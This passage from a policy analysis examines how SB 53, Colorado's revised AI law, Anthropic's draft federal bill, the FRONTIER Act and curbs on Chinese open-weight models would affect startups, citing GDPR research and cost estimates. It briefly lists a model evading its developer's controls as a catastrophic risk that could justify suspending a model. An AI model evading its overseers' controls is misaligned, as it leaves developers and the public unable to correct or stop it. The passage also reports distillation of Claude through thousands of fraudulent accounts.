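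A law can also affect startups through their contracts with large developers. A large developer that must report dangerous incidents might require its customers to report them to it quickly, or to pay its legal costs if their use of a model leads to a lawsuit. Few startups could refuse such terms, which SB 53 neither requires nor forbids.

Colorado limited this practice in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 act. Under the new law, developers and the businesses that use their systems cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law also divides liability between developers and employers according to fault, as Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) explains. This partly answers Sacks's complaint that a developer would be liable for its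 customers' decisions.

Finally, investors may avoid a startup because they fear that a law will cover it later. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise businesses to keep checking whether SB 53 applies to them, because its definitions "will likely expand over time". New York's regulators, unlike California's, can write some of the detailed rules themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But a startup that passes $500 million in revenue is very successful, and having to publish a safety framework at that point is a poor reason for an investor to turn it down.

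### What startups could gain

Startups that build applications on other companies' AI models cannot inspect those models. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments. A startup that sells software to hospitals could use these reports to compare models, and could show the reports to a hospital that asked whether the software was safe. Without them, the startup would have to test the models itself or trust the developers' marketing.

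The gain from SB 53 is probably modest, because leading developers already published much of the information it requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. SB 53 mainly makes it harder for a developer to stop publishing or to mislead its customers about catastrophic risks.

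SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If the state builds it and opens it to startups, they could save far more on computing than they spend on transparency reports. But the plan depends on money from the legislature, as California's Assembly Appropriations Committee noted in August 2025.

### Official estimates of the cost

The same committee estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, including about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department of Justice, but gave no figure for the cost to companies. Its analysis covered the July version of the bill, which still required independent audits.

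The closest official figure comes from a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials expected compliance to take 333 hours, according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, an analysis from AEI, a free-market think tank. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $50,000. The analysis argues that officials underestimate such costs, based partly on estimates from three chatbots, which are not good evidence. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380, and ChatGPT 280, which is lower than the official figure.

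Better figures exist for California's new privacy rules, which cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a small business would spend between $6,058 and $38,225 at first and then $16,377 a year. That annual cost is 80 percent of the $20,431 a typical business would spend, which shows how little such costs can shrink with a company's size.

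The agency expected the rules to cost 52,326 businesses a total of $4.8 billion over ten years. Its earlier estimate, for the rules as first proposed, was $3.5 billion in the first full year alone. According to a report commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, even the $3.5 billion estimate was far too low (CalChamber, 2025). Some application startups will have to pay these costs, but the costs come from a privacy law unrelated to frontier models.

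### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best economic research on technology rules and startups is about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The regulation covers companies of any size that process EU residents' personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019, comparing the change in the EU with the change in the United States to account for worldwide shifts in investment. EU ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than if they had followed the American trend, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 percent for those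 that relied most on data.

*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and Mario Leccese, covers 97,717 deals and finds that the retreat came mainly from American investors. The number of EU deals they led fell by 21 percent relative to American deals, while deals by EU investors did not fall significantly. The effect eased over time. A revised version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also finds that American investors led fewer EU deals and made fewer of them alone.

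This is good evidence that a technology law can deter investors from funding young companies. But much of the effect seems to come from investors facing an unfamiliar foreign law. American investors, many of whom work in California, are unlikely to find SB 53 as daunting. SB 53 also covers very few companies and imposes no fines on small ones. The findings apply better to broad laws like Colorado's original act.

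*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which covers 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, reports an even larger effect. When GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the missing apps included ones that many people would have used.

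Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Janßen and colleagues attribute to GDPR a loss of apps that Google caused. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day nearly two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. This is a serious objection because Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law.

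GDPR probably still had some effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had left the business altogether, so it may understate the harm.

The researchers' explanation also shows why the result applies poorly to SB 53. In their model, a developer launches an app if it expects the app to earn more than it costs to make, so a new expense eliminates the apps that were barely worth launching. Another $10,000 for compliance could easily stop the launch of an app that costs $50,000 to build. Even if SB 53's basic report and procedures cost $50,000, they would add less than 0.04 percent to the computing cost of an AI model at the law's compute threshold,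 which might be $140 million.

### Clear rules and uncertain ones

Other research on GDPR is mixed. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review for the Brookings Institution by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), cites a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits after the law took effect. Small technology firms did worse than average, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. But other studies found benefits, such as growing demand for privacy tools. The reviewers warn against generalising from GDPR to all technology regulation.

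There is stronger evidence that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. For instance, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators issue clear guidance.

This supports Sacks's wish for a single national standard but counts against the way the administration has pursued one. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that Trump's December 2025 order could itself harm innovation, because threatening to challenge state laws in court leaves companies unsure which laws will survive. Colorado's changes to its 2024 act created uncertainty too. A startup that prepared early would have wasted some money, although the repeal saved many others from spending any.

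### Would companies stay small to avoid the rules?

An exemption can also do harm if companies stop growing to keep it. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 workers, which must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number with just under 50 workers. From this excess and the shortage of larger firms, they estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would.

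The main losers were workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms. Small firms gained because the rules reduced the demand for labour, which let them pay lower wages, and they did not bear the regulatory costs. The economy lost about 3.4 percent of GDP under French conditions, where wages cannot easily fall.

Companies might also bunch just below SB 53's revenue threshold, but the effect would probably be small. Suppose being a large developer costs a company $5 million a year, and it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. Staying at $500 million in revenue would be more profitable only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. The French rules also cost a firm more with each worker it hires, whereas writing a safety framework costs about the same at $600 million in revenue as at $6 billion.

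The compute threshold might matter more to a company that already earns over $500 million and trains models below 10^26 operations. Crossing it would subject the company to all of SB 53's duties at once, so it could decide to train a slightly smaller model. This would be a real distortion, but few companies are in that position, and a company earning that much is not a struggling startup.

### Studies of AI laws

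Europe also offers the first evidence on a broad AI law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used 4.7 million European patent applications to compare the EU with the United States and other countries. They found that EU innovation did not decline in absolute terms after GDPR or the AI Act, and that the EU did better than the United States in AI patents. By their estimate, stricter regulation accounts for only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending as a share of GDP.

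But patents are a poor measure of how startups are doing. Many young software companies never apply for one, and large companies can file more patents while small ones close. The EU also paired the AI Act with subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips, so the law's effect is hard to isolate in the study.

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied AI healthcare devices over six years, using approvals, patent filings and venture funding. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the AI Act was announced, except in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The study is closer to the question about startups, but it covers one industry and the law's announcement rather than its enforcement.

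SB 53 will be hard to study in the same way. It has been in force only since January 2026 and covers few developers. Researchers also can't simply compare startups in California with those in Texas, because a developer can't avoid the law by moving its office. They could check whether large developers changed their prices or contracts after the law took effect, or whether investors became less willing to fund companies approaching the thresholds.

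### What startups and their associations say

A US Chamber of Commerce poll reported by CIO Dive found that 65 percent of small business owners were concerned about compliance and lawsuit costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up from 51 percent in 2024. The poll covered small businesses in general, most of which do not develop AI, and it measured owners' concern rather than their actual spending.

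European surveys come closer to measuring costs. Nearly a quarter of the founders in one survey said they had spent more than 30 percent of their budgets on compliance, according to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*. In The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, small EU and UK technology firms put the cost of regulatory delays at $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The association campaigns against such rules, and founders angry about regulation may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

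In the same survey, 60 percent of the firms said they had faced delayed access to frontier models. If those answers are accurate, a rule aimed at large developers can hurt the application startups that depend on their models. SB 53 is unlikely to cause such delays, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model.

Much of the other testimony is lobbying or political argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) warns that a patchwork of state laws could make it harder for startups to raise money, though it also wants a national strategy that addresses the safety of frontier models. Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) argue in *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* that big firms can absorb compliance costs that startups cannot. Tanenblatt has a professional interest in the subject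 because he heads the public policy practice at the law firm Dentons. Crenshaw (2025) describes the US Chamber's model of what Colorado's 2024 law would cost if applied nationwide, but Colorado has since repealed that law.

Some officials with less at stake have made similar criticisms of broad laws. When Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, he said it would be especially hard on startups without large legal departments. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) also quotes Connecticut's chief innovation officer, who warned legislators that even carefully written rules can have "an unintended chilling effect". Both were talking about bills that would have covered many ordinary uses of AI.

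Frazier noted the complaint that SB 53's revenue exemption doesn't really spare startups. Engine argues that a standard designed for the largest models still affects the companies that build on them. Neither gives a figure or names a company that has paid more or accepted worse terms because of a frontier AI law.

Such rules are unlikely to harm startups through higher prices. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spent $10 million a year on compliance and passed all of it on to its customers, a startup that paid it $1 million a year would pay another $200. Contract terms could matter more, since a promise to cover a developer's legal costs could ruin a small company. Engine or another association could strengthen its case considerably by publishing examples of such terms.

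### The investment boom

AI startups attracted a great deal of investment while states were passing these laws. AI companies received 64.5 percent of American venture investment by value in 2025, according to NVCA. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) found that they accounted for nearly half of venture funding worldwide.

Investment has also boomed under Europe's stricter rules. *State of AI in Europe* (2026), by the data company Dealroom and the technology investor Prosus, puts European AI funding at a record $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58 percent in a year. AI startups took 55 percent of European venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to *Europe’s VCs and Regulators Have More in Common Than They Think* (2026).

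People are also founding more companies. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, Marchesi and Tang estimate that after ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in the industries where AI could most help people start a firm. Bena, Bian and Giannetti put the increase at about 20 percent in the industries most exposed to AI. Many of these new firms use AI without selling it, but US Census researchers also found a jump in 2023 in applications to start businesses that planned to develop or use AI.

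These figures make it hard to believe that state laws have devastated startups, but they don't rule out real damage. If European funding would have grown by 80 percent without regulation, growth of 58 percent would mean that startups received about 12 percent less than they otherwise would have. Nobody knows how much funding would have grown. A fall in funding wouldn't prove Sacks right either, because investors might have decided that AI companies were overpriced.

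The totals are also a poor measure of how small companies are doing. In the first half of 2026, 73 percent of European AI funding went to 38 companies that each raised more than $100 million. Hundreds of small startups could have failed to raise any money without changing the total much.

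## Would Anthropic's 2026 federal bill reach startups?

Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover some challenger developers that the state laws do not, because its compute threshold is one-tenth of theirs. On 17 October 2026, Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", which is unlikely because most startups never train a large model. But his objection to the threshold is stronger than anything he said about SB 53.

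### From the June framework to the draft

The draft was developed from the Advanced AI Framework, which accompanied Amodei's June essay. The framework's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs applies only to developers that also meet a revenue or spending test, so a smaller company has no obligations under it, however much computing it uses.

Anthropic (2026) proposed much heavier duties for the companies it does cover than SB 53 imposes. These companies would have to publish a risk report every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, and let at least one independent evaluator examine their most capable models. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic was less sure how the government should block a dangerous model and offered several options, including one in which an agency would have to sue.

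The spending test makes the framework stricter than SB 53 for the best-funded startups. The hypothetical challenger with $2 billion in investment and $20 million in revenue would avoid SB 53's heaviest duties. Under the framework, it would face the full set of duties once it spent more than $1 billion in a year on AI research and development. That makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

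Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic also wanted Congress not to preempt state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The framework defines such a law as one at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes.

By the end of September, Anthropic had a 37-page bill, which it showed to a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's and said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was unfinished. It had an empty findings section, blanks in place of some penalties, and three possible titles, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

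### How the draft works

The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train one. Like SB 53, it has two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. Rijo describes the safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations as duties of the biggest laboratories, so smaller frontier developers would presumably have lighter duties.

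The process for stopping a model has four steps:

1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department. The developer can pay the evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the results.
2. The evaluator assesses the developer and its frontier models every 180 days.
3. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
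4. Commerce can then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm, a threshold SB 53 sets at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

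These rules could affect application startups even though they don't train frontier models. If a court suspended a version of Claude, the companies that build on it could lose it for more than six weeks. But such orders would probably be rare, and the court would have to consider the harm to users before issuing one. The draft doesn't appear to make developers wait for approval before each release, so Sacks's August complaint about "a DMV for AI" doesn't fit it well.

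The preemption clause would help application startups less than they might hope. It would override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so a challenger developer would have one set of rules instead of three fairly similar ones. But states would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. A startup selling a chatbot in Oregon, Georgia and Tennessee would probably still face three quite different laws, which is the patchwork startups have most reason to complain about.

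### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

Sacks opened his post by asking whether 10^25 FLOPs is still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This was a considerable concession, because he had attacked the idea of a federal regulator two months earlier. It also narrows the disagreement, since Anthropic says it too wants to regulate only frontier companies.

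The answer to his question is no. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, used nearly four times as much computing as the threshold. By the usual formula for training compute, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and a model of that size would not be a frontier model in late 2026.

A well-funded startup could also afford the computing for 10^25 operations, at about $14 million, a tenth of the estimate for SB 53's threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the same computing would cost about $3.4 million after four years.

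Sacks is right that the bill's coverage would grow, but "most of Silicon Valley" is a great exaggeration. Even at the lower price, one training run would cost more than five years of the average seed-stage startup's budget. Most startups have no reason to attempt one, because they can pay for someone else's model or adapt an open-weight one. An efficient design, such as a trillion-parameter model that uses only 5 percent of its parameters per token, could also stay below even the draft's threshold.

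The draft's treatment of adapted models could make Sacks's prediction more realistic. Rijo reports that it counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification". A startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have a frontier model, whereas the same model would be far below the threshold under the state laws. As with SB 53, it is less clear whether the startup would become a frontier developer. If it would, becoming one would cost far less, since 10^22 operations of fine-tuning cost about $14,000, which thousands of startups could afford.

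Congress could easily remove this risk by counting only a developer's own computing, or by adopting the $10 million minimum for adapted models that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047.

The revenue test is the other protection for startups, and it should exempt nearly all of them from the most expensive duties. The June framework did not cover a company that met neither the revenue test nor the spending test, but the draft treats such a company as a frontier developer, though its duties may be light. Anthropic could answer much of Sacks's objection by restoring the June rule.

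It could also make the threshold move. The framework would have an agency review the criteria for coverage at least once a year, with advice from industry and others. The agency might well raise the threshold as training runs of 10^25 operations became common. It might also lower the threshold, because Anthropic expects that developers may need less computing over time to train a dangerous model. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Under either change, a startup with an efficient but dangerous model could lose an exemption that it would have kept under a fixed number. Another option is to define the frontier relative to the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10^27 operations and the law covered models within a factor of ten of it, the threshold would be 10^26 and would rise as developers did larger runs.

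### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a rival to Anthropic's draft, is a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 after circulating an earlier version in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June version closely followed the three state laws but had penalties of up to $1 million a day. It also used revenue to decide who counted as a frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could therefore have trained frontier models without having any obligations under the bill.

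The July bill closed that gap. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register and undergo an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess them continually. The LessWrong post estimates that about five companies would fall into this category.

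The spending figures are hard to avoid through accounting, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation whether or not a company records it as an expense.

| | Compute threshold | Who has the heaviest duties | Smaller developers above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue | Basic reports and whistleblower protections |
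| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | No duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 | Large developers, with a $500 million revenue test | Covered as frontier developers, probably with lighter duties |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | About five "very large" developers | Basic reports; safety frameworks and audits for "large" developers |

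Neither bill is easier on every startup. Anthropic's draft would cover a young company that has $20 million in revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, but FRONTIER would not. Now suppose a challenger has $100 million in revenue, has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. FRONTIER would treat it as a large developer and require an annual audit, but its revenue would be well below the level set by the revenue test in Anthropic's draft.

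Sacks's argument about the threshold therefore favors FRONTIER, because 10^26 is much closer to the frontier. But an audit costs far more than a basic report. A challenger that expected to raise billions before earning much might reasonably prefer Anthropic's bill.

### The opposite complaint

AI safety advocates attacked the draft for doing too little about the most powerful companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER. This criticism is compatible with Sacks's objection that the bill would cover too many companies.

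One complaint about Anthropic's draft is that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested licences, public ratings and a common fund to pay evaluators so that they would not depend on the companies they assessed.

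The critics also think the draft makes it too hard to stop a dangerous model. Commerce would have to make its own case in court, and the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. States could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risks either, so Calvin thinks a court order would probably be harder to get than it is now.

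Hashim's other main objection is that the draft is rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He does think the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

These criticisms are persuasive given Anthropic's own condition for preemption. A bill that lets evaluators certify themselves is weaker than the framework's best measures. The spokesperson was right that the draft turned the framework's ideas into legislation, but it left out some of the most important ones.

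Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the following days. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said the standard for blocking a model could not be so high that the government never used the power. He added that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, by which he meant the casualty and damage figures taken from California law, not the compute threshold that Sacks had criticised.

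Cimino had compared the court process to emergency orders on workplace safety and chemicals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. That would be safer if a model were dangerous, but it would expose application startups to sudden suspensions before any judge had reviewed them.

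Revisions that satisfied these critics could therefore burden startups more in some ways. If states could set their own standards for evaluators, a company whose revenue had just crossed the bill's threshold might need evaluations that met several standards. Sacks's objection is easier to meet, because Congress could raise the compute threshold to 10^26 without weakening the rules for Anthropic or OpenAI.

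When the draft leaked, it had no sponsor, bill number or committee. FRONTIER was further along, and in October Stanciuc described it as already before Congress. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced it three months earlier.

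## Would limits on open-weight models harm startups?

A rule that stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would hurt many startups, as Sacks says. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a ban, and its public proposals support this denial. But the company does want to make it harder for Chinese laboratories to build good models, which would probably leave startups with worse free models to choose from.

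The dispute intensified after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The model ranked fourth in the world on a widely used index of model performance. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, meaning that it was trained on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied this. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that some officials had repeatedly proposed restrictions on Chinese open models, and that others had blocked them for fear of discouraging innovation. That week nearly 200 startups signed a letter urging Trump not to cut off the open models they build on.

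Sacks made his remark about a dagger around the same time. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China’s open-source models*, wrote that American laboratories view the Chinese models as essentially stolen goods, so the idea that theft had tainted them did not originate with Sacks.

### Why startups want open weights

Instead of paying Anthropic for each use of Claude, a startup can download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips, or pay one of several hosting companies that compete on price. It can also train the model further on its own data and keep the modified model.

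How much a startup saves by running an open-weight model on rented chips depends on how heavily it uses the model. Suppose the model needs eight chips that rent for $2 an hour each. They cost about $11,700 a month, whether busy or idle. A startup that pays an AI laboratory $3,000 a month would lose money by switching, but one that pays $60,000 could save most of it if eight chips can handle its traffic. Smaller startups can still save by using a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its chips over many customers.

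Sacks also argued that developers can run a downloaded model on their own servers without sending data to China. He said that stealing a model's weights would be software theft, but that training on its outputs, known as distillation, is different, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*. He thinks labs that dislike distillation should strengthen their own safeguards and enforce their terms of service. He later called Anthropic hypocritical for claiming a right to train on other people's work while objecting when others train on Claude's outputs.

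The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but Anthropic also objects to how the Chinese companies got the outputs, which it says involved thousands of fraudulent accounts. A company could consistently defend training on public text and object to the use of fraudulent accounts.

### Cursor and Thinking Machines

Sacks's first example is accurate. Cursor's researchers chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for their coding model Composer 2, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). They trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 competes with the strongest frontier models on Cursor's own benchmark and costs significantly less to run.

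Moonshot said, however, that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026), so Cursor didn't simply download it for free.

The second example gets an important detail wrong. Thinking Machines says it trained its model, Inkling, from scratch, so it did not start from Kimi's weights. But Raschka explains that after the initial training, the company fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and then used most of its remaining compute for reinforcement learning.

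The correction arguably helps Sacks's case. In February 2026, before either American company released its model, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. If the government treated both Kimi and anything trained on its outputs as tainted, the label could apply to a model that an American startup had built itself.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

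In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. It wanted the government's help, but Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

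On 27 July, Amodei gave the company's fullest account of its position. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. In his view, stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop an authoritarian government from building a powerful model in secret. Nor would it stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses it would affect. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that protecting them had never been his goal.

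He asked for three things instead:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

On testing, he praised industry proposals that would completely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

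### Do these requests amount to a ban?

Some critics think so. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that supports open models, argues that Anthropic is "effectively" asking the government to ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models. It says that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, and that a ban would demolish the American companies that host, fine-tune or build on them. The Washington Examiner article calls "open-source restrictions" the first pillar of Amodei's plan. It cites his June proposal on safety testing and his Senate testimony that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". But the safety-testing proposal applies to closed models too.

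Critics have also conflated Anthropic with OpenAI. Dean Ball, who was by then at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies using Chinese models. Newcomer's *High Stakes Battle Over China Policy* raises the question of whether Ball also wanted this to happen, and reports that Sacks denounced his comments. Ball's comments are not evidence of what Anthropic proposed.

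But one possible result could fairly be called "effectively" a ban. Amodei wants "policy interventions" against distillation but does not say which. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That would in effect stop Americans from using the laboratories' technology without a licence. If the government punished distillation that way, startups would lose access to the models without a formal ban. They could keep using the models if it instead punished the people running fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by saying that it opposes this use of the Entity List.

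Even a narrow crackdown would have a drawback for startups. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. If he is right, stopping it would make the free models that startups use improve more slowly, and some startups would go back to paying for Claude. Anthropic would benefit commercially from its own proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong to stop people from using Claude fraudulently.

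### Amodei's August argument

In his August post, Amodei wrote that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", meaning roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps hardware providers. He thought good rules could still allow open-weight models, with tests for those approaching the frontier.

His point about chips is sound for anyone who wants to serve a model to hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker for a startup, which needs far fewer chips and can rent them from many companies, whereas only Anthropic sets the price of Claude. The need for chips also gives some of Anthropic's opponents a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter eventually signed by 77 organizations, defends open models as a source of competition, and Nvidia sells the chips needed to run them.

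A testing requirement could still let most startups operate, but some that train open-weight models would be close to the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters per token, on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach it.

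Chinese models are the harder problem because, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out, American regulators can't directly control a Chinese laboratory's release. If only American developers had to wait for tests, an American startup with an open model could lose customers to a Chinese rival that released immediately. The government could prevent this by forbidding American companies to use untested models, but startups would then face something close to the ban Amodei rejects.

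Amodei answers that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons. That may be true of biology, but it's much less clear that China would submit its models to tests for cyberattacks. Until it does, Sacks has a reasonable objection to the testing plan.

### How many startups use Chinese models?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many startups use open-weight models. In July, Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. The estimate is secondhand and seems much too high for startups in general. It would be more believable as a share of the much smaller group of startups that already use open-weight models.

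The best recent evidence comes from a joint report that Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), states that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year from the leading site for open models. In a recent independent ranking, the top American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese.

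These numbers show that Chinese models are popular, but neither downloads nor OpenRouter traffic measures what share of startups depend on them. A single download may come from a hobbyist who never uses the model or a company that runs it a million times a day. OpenRouter's data also excludes companies that run models themselves or buy access directly from a lab.

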